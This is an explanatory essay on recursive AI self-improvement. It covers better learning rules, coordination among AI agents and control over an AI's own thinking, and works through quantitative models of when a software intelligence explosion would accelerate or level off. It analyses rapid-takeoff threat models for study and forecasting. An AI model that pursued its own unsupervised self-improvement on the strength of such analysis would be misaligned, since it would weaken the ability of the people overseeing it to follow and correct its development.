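# How AI systems might rapidly improve themselves: better learning rules, coordination between AIs, and control over their own thinking

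## What are the proposed routes, and what would count as rapid self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. People may still do part of the work. The idea is some sixty years old, and AI companies now write about it as something that could happen soon. AI systems might find a better rule for learning from experience, work together better than people or today's AIs can, or use their own computation, memory and attention more wisely. Any of these would be useful in itself. The larger claim is that one of them, or a combination, could set off a rapid takeoff, in which years of AI progress at the recent pace happen within months or less.

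### How a large model learns and works

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed design for using them. The design combines the weights with input text to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output.

Pretraining comes first. A program runs the model on a batch of text from an enormous collection of human writing and measures the error at each point, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how quickly the error would change if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to decide how far and in which direction to move each weight. The simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, multiplies each weight's gradient by a small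 number called the step size and subtracts the result from the weight. If the gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program then repeats this with the next batch.

In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A checker scores the attempts, and the update makes the choices behind the high-scoring ones more likely. Over the past year, these later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop from human-level general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). The learning rule is the whole procedure, including the optimizer, that turns experience into changes in the model. The weights freeze when training ends, so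 conversations with users don't change them. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training without losing earlier skills, remains an open problem.

Inference is the process of running a finished model. A model can use more computation at this stage, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by trying several answers and picking one. This often improves the results, even though the weights stay the same.

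An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, memory and a goal. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software around the model. At each step, the harness assembles the context, which is the text given to the model. The model then outputs a request for an action, such as running a program. The harness carries out the action, and the result can be included in the next context.

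### Effective compute and compute multipliers

Better software can substitute for more chips, so researchers measure both on one scale called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method needs a third of the computation that the old one needed for the same result, it has a compute multiplier of 3. A laboratory with 100 units of physical computation that adopts the method now has 300 units of effective compute.

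The research group Epoch AI draws this as a curve of capability against training computation. An innovation shifts the curve to the left, so developers can get the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same amount. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an example in dollars, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. With a multiplier of 2, a score of 40% on some coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and a score of 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million.

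Genewein and colleagues put recent growth at about 1.5 times a year from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. The algorithms figure is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates under which the computation needed for a fixed result halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It counts later training stages as well as pretraining, and it tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. This disagreement matters because a multiplier on the speed of progress means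 little without knowing the ordinary rate.

The rate at which effective compute converts into ability is also unknown. If each equal step in capability needs ten times the effective compute of the step before, tenfold growth in effective compute every year produces only linear progress. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly, exponentially, or at some rate in between.

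### From the intelligence explosion to AI that helps build AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since questioned Good's certainty, and asks how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its improvements to improve itself.

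Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had earlier given the explosion a more definite mechanism. He coined the term "seed AI", which the forum LessWrong defines as a general AI that starts the process by rewriting its own source code. In 2008 he debated the prospect on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson, and the posts later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. There he described recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". He expected that a new AI would stall almost at once if left to itself, and that its programmers would have to help it improve until its own changes were large enough to lead to further changes.

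Language models are poorly suited to improving themselves by rewriting their source code, because their abilities sit in billions of trained weights and there is comparatively little code to rewrite. They can, however, do the work of an AI laboratory. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Fortune's 2026 report on the essay similarly describes it as AI building its successors without humans driving each step. Most of the essay's evidence, however, concerns a looser process already under way, in which models write code and run experiments while people choose the problems.

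In the "easy" version described by a short forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs. In the "hard" version, an AI changes its own architecture and somehow keeps all its memories and goals. Readers replied that the two lie on a continuum, and gave the example of Claude writing most of the code for the tool through which programmers use it.

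The meaning of "self" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats the concept as speculative and asks what the self is. Genewein and colleagues take the word to mean only that the process refers back to itself. That seems right, and it favours the broad sense of the term. The question here is about speed, and a loop that includes people can still get faster with each cycle.

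### The three routes

A better learning rule would let a model learn more from the same data or computation. The most direct approach is a program that searches for update rules to replace the ones people designed, which Genewein and colleagues list among current attempts at self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues describe a related method for language models called SEAL. The model writes its own training material, or instructions for its own update, and a fine-tuning run then changes its weights. The updated model attempts some tasks, and its score is used as the reward for writing that material. Over time, the model learns to write material that it learns better from. SEAL changes only part of the learning rule, because gradient descent still updates the weights.

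Coordination is about what many AIs can do together. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computation. The result is impressive, but it is limited evidence about coordination. Two people working an ordinary week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and the essay gives no figure for a single agent working alone for 800 hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

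Control over one's own thinking is the least familiar of the three routes. At any moment, an agent can reason further, check a step, look something up or stop. Its context is also limited, so it must keep some things and drop others. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth the time and computing power they take. ACON, another system in Zhou and colleagues' survey, follows written guidelines to compress an agent's record of what it has seen and done. It improves the guidelines by comparing runs that succeeded with the full record against runs that failed with the compressed one, then revising the guidelines to preserve the missing information. Other projects train the model itself to manage its memory. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, name Memory-R1 and AgeMem, which learn when to store, update and retrieve information.

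### Code, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement differently, by analogy with how humans became more capable.

The "genetic" type of self-improvement works through code and designs, such as architectures, optimizers, search algorithms and chips. These determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and computation, and how efficiently it gets there. AI developers, or AIs themselves, can edit them quickly and in detail, whereas humans have barely been able to change their own genes.

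The "memetic" type works through reusable data and knowledge. Any stored product of thought counts if it saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a note an agent leaves for itself. The next generation of models can also train on these products. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play this way while its design stayed fixed. It searched for good moves, trained on what it found, and then searched better.

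"Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists work more efficiently, which frees resources that the group invests in growth and finer specialisation. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity while farming or hunting for his own food, no matter how many books he owned.

A better optimizer clearly belongs to the genetic type. SEAL fits less well because it improves the model through data that the model wrote, so it involves both code and data. Continual learning also involves both. Genewein and colleagues class it as memetic improvement when it means accumulating notes and knowledge, but a method that let a model safely update its weights while in use would be a new design, and therefore genetic.

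Coordination between AI systems mostly does not yet count as cooperative improvement in DeepMind's sense, which requires that specialisation save resources and that the group repeatedly reinvest the savings. Adding more agents to a problem is a single step up in scale, and communication overhead grows with the group. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that today's AI collectives often gain from working in parallel, with only superficial specialisation in which the same general model is given different instructions. The Claude agents' shared findings are closer to memetic improvement, if later agents reuse them.

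The scheme has no separate category for control over thinking. A better policy for when to stop reasoning counts as a change of design, and the notes and conclusions that good reasoning produces count as data. The scheme also includes improvements that fall outside all three routes. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is clearly improvement through code, and it could raise effective compute a good deal, but a model can achieve it without any new idea about how to learn.

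### One-time gains and gains that feed the next

Even a large gain may not lead to further gains. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to buy one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 too. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there for as long as he keeps the bond. If he had used the payments to buy more bonds, his income would have kept growing each year.

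A self-optimizing compiler can improve itself only once. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimizing one makes the resulting program run faster. When it compiles its own code, it becomes a faster compiler. Compiling itself again brings no further gain, because the faster version applies the same optimizations as the old one. EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb, got a little further. Some of the modified rules produced more useful modifications before the process stalled.

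Liu and colleagues make the distinction precise. They separate the thing that changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects the changes. With the details stripped out, their formula is

new system = improver (old system, feedback)

A laboratory can improve an AI system many times without changing the improver. The improvement becomes recursive only when the improver gets better too. This may happen because the system is itself the improver, as when a coding agent edits its own code, or because the laboratory uses the new system in its research.

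The strength of the effect is an empirical question in each case. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that researchers were given a better version of their product for free, and asking how much faster they would work. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future would barely speed up Intel's chip engineers, perhaps shortening the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing power was not what limited them. If the engineers were software running on the chips, faster chips would speed up everything they did. A reader objected that chip design already relied on heavy simulation, so old computers would slow engineers more than Yudkowsky supposed. Neither had measurements. Hanson's more fundamental objection was that growth can fail to accelerate even in a loop where each factor helps the next. The mathematics of growth determines which loops accelerate.

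### Three tests: size, scale and feedback

The size of a gain is easiest to state as a compute multiplier and compare with the usual pace of software progress. At the commonly estimated pace of threefold a year, a multiplier of 3 equals one year of progress. By MIRI's figures, it equals three to five months.

The same arithmetic shows how much software progress a rapid takeoff would require. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of tenfold a year, three years of progress amount to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that increase had to happen in six months, hardware and spending would contribute a factor of about 2 at their recent growth rates, and software would have to contribute the remaining factor of 500. If ordinary software progress has been faster than threefold a year, the required factor is even larger, because three years of progress then amount to more. For comparison,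 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that capabilities at Anthropic have lately advanced at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is a marked acceleration, but still far short of three years of progress in six months.

Another question is whether an improvement found on small models holds up on large ones. Researchers try out ideas on small models because large ones cost too much, but an idea's multiplier may shrink, vanish or grow with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of an algorithm with a multiplier of 2 in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and of 1,000 in a run of 10^25. Anyone who tested it only at the small size would have thought it a minor improvement. A team at the University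 of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past did need a great deal of computation to develop and validate. If that pattern holds, even an AI with brilliant ideas would have trouble identifying them if it had few chips. The method from the Claude agents' work on weak supervision had the more ordinary problem of not transferring cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

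The last test is feedback, meaning whether the gain helps to produce the next one. Hanson's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could publicly demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were right about nearly everything, but this did not make them radically more productive, even at improving their own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explains the limited gain by arguing that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that the tools did too little to speed up the engineering. AI feedback could also fail because of what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Each round of improvement needs a test or judge that can tell a better system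 from a worse one, and nobody yet knows how to build evaluators that keep up once the systems surpass the people who check them.

Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a training program does very well on size. Its standing on scale is unclear, because the program trains a small model and code for thousands of chips has other bottlenecks. On feedback, faster code brings the next discovery closer if slow training runs were holding up Anthropic's researchers, but if they lacked a good idea about what to train, it only gets them the same answer sooner.

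## When does an efficiency gain feed on itself, and when does it level off?

A laboratory that makes its software more efficient can do more research on the same chips, including research into the next improvement. But the next improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from many industries that research effort keeps rising while each unit of effort achieves less. Even as improvements get harder, progress can still accelerate if the work done each month grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

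### The basic feedback model

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed amount of hardware. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

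Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

The general version needs two quantities. S is the efficiency of the software, and E is all the research effort that has ever gone into it. In suitable units,

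S = E^r

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E. So S doubles whenever E grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. With fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to S, so twice as many of them share the work. Dividing by two gives the time:

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

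When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine times the length of the first. The formula must stop applying before then, because efficiency can't become infinite. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in under a year, but progress is much slower afterwards.

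A rapid takeoff doesn't require infinite efficiency. The 500-fold software gain that would fit three years of progress into six months is about nine doublings. The table shows how long nine doublings would take if the first took one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Time for the endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | no limit |
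| 0.9 | 1.08 | 12.5 months | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 9 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.9 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Over this range, crossing r = 1 makes less difference than discussions of it suggest. If the first doubling takes one month, nine doublings take about a year at r = 0.9 and about seven months at r = 1.1. The starting pace matters at least as much. If the first doubling took six months, nine doublings would take three years even at r = 1.2.

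Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and argue that fully automating AI research would shorten this, by their rough estimate, to a month or two. After training a frontier model, the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably many millions. They also allow for a weaker start, in which the first suitable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

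### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to observe. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which studied image recognition from 2012 to 2022. The efficiency of training those systems doubled about every nine months. As a proxy for effort, Epoch counted the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4.

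For other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic problems. Much of this software has little to do with language models. Eth and Davidson add a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, which they get by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

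They then adjust r upwards, because the figures for training efficiency leave out some improvements. Including gains from fine-tuning and from the software around a model might double r, and including new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

The result depends heavily on those adjustments. Without them, the most relevant estimate is 1.4, with a range that extends below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and again found that much of the probability lies above 1 but the ranges extend below it. The measures of research input and output are also poor.

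Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they used, which grew enormously over the same years. Some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers must have come from running more experiments. If so, r overstates what extra researchers could achieve on the same hardware.

Even so, these estimates support some large forecasts. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that such an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They give about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. These are years of progress at the recent rate, which came from both chips and software, but the explosion would achieve it through software alone.

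### More researchers and the same chips

In the basic model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. The gain from adding researchers therefore depends on how far extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists often start with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Doubling labour on fixed hardware then multiplies output by about 1.4, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2.

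The result can be much worse than that. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly 1. Below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is

output = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

One unit of each gives an output of 1. Ten units of labour raise output to 1.82 and a hundred raise it to 1.98, but no amount of labour raises it above 2. Near that ceiling, more labour adds almost nothing to output, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the one before. Even with r = 4, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

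Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware would require better algorithms to make further proportional improvements easier to find. A constant group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

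Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that can easily replace researchers with computing should buy much more computing per employee. They looked for this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a major obstacle.

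But perhaps only experiments close to the size of the best current models are informative, and those need more compute as the models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of such experiments it could support. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

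The data don't show which version is right. The first uses better measurements, but if it were right, accounting for the size of frontier training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold.

The second version has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This held the number of frontier experiments constant, although they wanted to measure the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fraction is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*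 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong fraction would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the ratio shifted over the decade.

Eth and Davidson regard experiment compute as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion, and suggest a way around it. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a given size, but not if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Better algorithms also let the laboratory train what is in effect a larger model, and a test close to that size takes as big a share of its chips as before. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how well small experiments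 predict large ones, which may well differ from one kind of improvement to another.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

The other obstacle is training time. An improved AI can't help with research until someone has built it, and training a new model can take months. At r = 1.2, though, the doublings would eventually have to take a day, then an hour, then a second.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, centres his analysis on this delay, which he calls the generation time, the time one full turn of the improvement loop takes. Suppose that in each turn a system adds the square of its capability to what it already has. If it starts at 2 and each turn takes six months, it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in two years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on any given date because the system has completed only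 a finite number of turns, each with a finite gain. A continuous equation with the same rule reaches infinity after three months, before the first turn has produced an improved system.

Growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, therefore needs infinitely many turns before that date. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, the first doubling might take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The whole series would end after four years.

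To produce an asymptote, the generation time has to shrink toward zero fast enough that all the turns together take a finite time. If the second turn takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If the times shrink only slightly faster, so that turn n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, the total is finite, and even small and dwindling gains can produce an asymptote. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

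Between exponential growth and an asymptote lies a class of growth that simpler models overlook. Ord's standard example is a quantity A whose percentage growth rate is proportional to its own logarithm:

dA/dt = A log A

When A rises from 100 to 10,000, its growth rate doubles. A therefore grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord thinks such a rule is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes a little more as the others' discoveries accumulate. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations produces double exponential growth. If each turn takes some minimum time, however, this growth occurs whenever the gains per turn increase more than in proportion to A.

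The basic model belongs to the simpler kind. In it, S grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so any r above 1 gives an asymptote. (Ord uses the letter r for that whole exponent, so his figures are not comparable with those of Eth and Davidson.)

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, developing a better pretraining method takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they probably run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as automation removes human delays, settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off.

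A takeoff could happen well before that. Suppose a laboratory is to gain 500-fold in six months. If each generation takes three months, there is time for two, and each must make the software about 22 times as efficient. That is nearly three years of software progress per generation at the commonly estimated pace of threefold a year. If a generation takes one month, each of the six must make the software 2.8 times as efficient. If it takes one week, a gain of 27% per generation is enough.

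Eth and Davidson expect that efficiency gains could keep shortening training runs, so training delays would slow an explosion but not stop it. This is consistent with Ord's mathematics as long as the runs do keep getting shorter. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the absence of an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

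### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids the disputed term in its title and instead studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. It draws AI development as a diagram in which every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

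In the core model of Cunningham and colleagues, software progress feeds back on itself through two loops. In the first, existing software affects how easily researchers find further improvements. In the second, better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up the search for improvements. Software progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.5 because ideas are getting harder to find. If the second has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the second loop rises to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

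In later versions of the model, shortages of data, chips or human judgement can weaken the second loop as it runs. Revenue from AI can strengthen it by paying for more chips, although that takes longer. These versions also separate narrow abilities, such as optimizing code against a clear score, from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, because progress in narrow abilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in broad ones.

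They think AI will probably help with some parts of development more than others, producing "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the computation of a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all of that process's computation, the run would still need half as much computation as before. Gains are also limited when there is little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. The early part of a spurt could look just like the start of an explosion.

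To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three factors. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They set it at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much capability increases when software becomes more efficient, which they estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results on many benchmarks.

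Given values for the first and third factors, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The authors estimate a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That estimate assumes a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic staff, a figure the authors consider very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

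The gap between 9% and 15% is weak reassurance because it depends on two poorly known numbers, the return to research and the productivity gain from AI. The highest estimate of software progress that they list is tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research inputs grew threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their 9%. But if AI only doubled productivity over those 16 points, the gain was about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

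### Will r stay the same?

All these calculations apply past estimates of r to the future, and there is some reason to trust this. Software efficiency has grown at a fairly steady rate for years, even as the easier ideas were used up. For computer hardware, which has a longer record, Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, although he and Eth now think those figures may be somewhat high. They accept that r must fall as software approaches physical limits, but see no good reason why those limits should lie just above the level of a human researcher.

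The strongest reason for doubt is that past estimates come from a world in which the research workforce grew by a few times a year at most. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that standard models assume doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how large the effort already is. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, make them, test them and start again. The tools available at any moment limit how much effort a project can put to use.

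Part of that limit comes from coordination between agents, and part comes from the experiments themselves, since many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but each run still takes time. The standard result holds if the limit rises as fast as research effort, but if it rises more slowly, an explosion may come later or not at all. Trammell believes that a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter constraint, so historical data provide little information about this limit.

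Growing computing power raises a similar problem, because some past improvements gave much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by the available training compute. On fixed hardware, progress would then stop however clever the researchers were. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to huge runs because they expected to have them, and that with a fixed supply of chips, researchers would look for methods suited to smaller runs.

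AI agents doing research may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares improvements to apples on a tree, where agents pick the low ones first. Many pretraining improvements are near the top, because learning whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. In a METR test consistent with this model, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas improvements by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each additional 1%. However, the test held the agents' ability fixed. A more capable successor might find improvements that these agents could not, and an explosion would depend on each generation of AI doing so.

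As Ord points out, no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth reaches an asymptote, because that depends on the entire course of the process, and a slow stretch can precede a fast one. An estimate of r above or below 1 is therefore only some evidence for or against an explosion. For a rapid takeoff, though, it is enough that r stays near or above 1 for about nine doublings, provided that the first is short. A limit at a thousand times the present efficiency would end the acceleration only after the takeoff.

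### What a single improvement would have to change

Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that makes its AI researchers three times as efficient to run, and that the discovery uses no research effort. The laboratory now has three times as many of them, so every later doubling takes a third of the time it would have taken, but this one-time gain doesn't change r. At r = 1.2, the series of doublings that would have taken nine months takes three. At r = 0.7, progress jumps ahead and then slows as before, and after about four more doublings, a doubling takes as long as it did just before the discovery.

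An improvement can turn a slowing process into an accelerating one only if it helps again with each doubling. When r = 0.9, each doubling of efficiency takes 8% longer than the last, and a single threefold gain would not change that trend. But suppose every doubling also makes each AI researcher 10% more productive, perhaps because better systems are better at choosing what to try. The workforce's output then grows by a factor of 2.2 per doubling instead of 2, and each doubling takes about 2% less time than the one before.

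A shorter generation time matters most when AI researchers are waiting for a new model. A method that safely updated a working model every week would allow 26 generations in six months, while quarterly training runs allow two. But for this to speed up progress as much as it suggests, each update would have to make the AI better at research. If the updates only added facts or adjusted its habits, the important improvements would still have to wait for the next training run.

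If experiments are the bottleneck, the most valuable discovery would be a way to learn more from small ones. If a laboratory could trust tests at a thousandth of full size instead of a hundredth, it could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that a single improvement of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, researchers would have to keep finding ways to predict the behaviour of ever larger models from experiments that were ever smaller relative to those models.

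## How much room is left for a better learning rule?

The feedback model assumes that research can keep doubling software efficiency, which depends on what improvements are left to find. Some researchers expect the largest undiscovered gain to come from changing how AI learns, mainly because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

### One update, step by step

Take a toy model with only two weights. It multiplies its input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Suppose the correct answer is 7.

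The learning rule first measures the error, commonly as the square of the miss, which here is 1. If the output rose by a tiny amount, the squared error would fall by twice that amount. If the first weight rose by a tiny amount, the output would rise by three times as much, because the second weight multiplies the change by 3. The gradient for the first weight is the product of these two rates, −2 × 3 = −6. With a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent subtracts 0.01 × (−6) from the weight, which rises from 2 to 2.06. If the second weight stays at 3, the output moves to 6.18 and the squared error falls to about 0.67.

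Large models do this for billions of weights at once, using a method called backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, reusing each layer's result for the layer before. This solves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each weight contributed to the error. The first weight's gradient depended on the value of the second weight, and in a deep network each weight's gradient depends on all the weights between that weight and the output.

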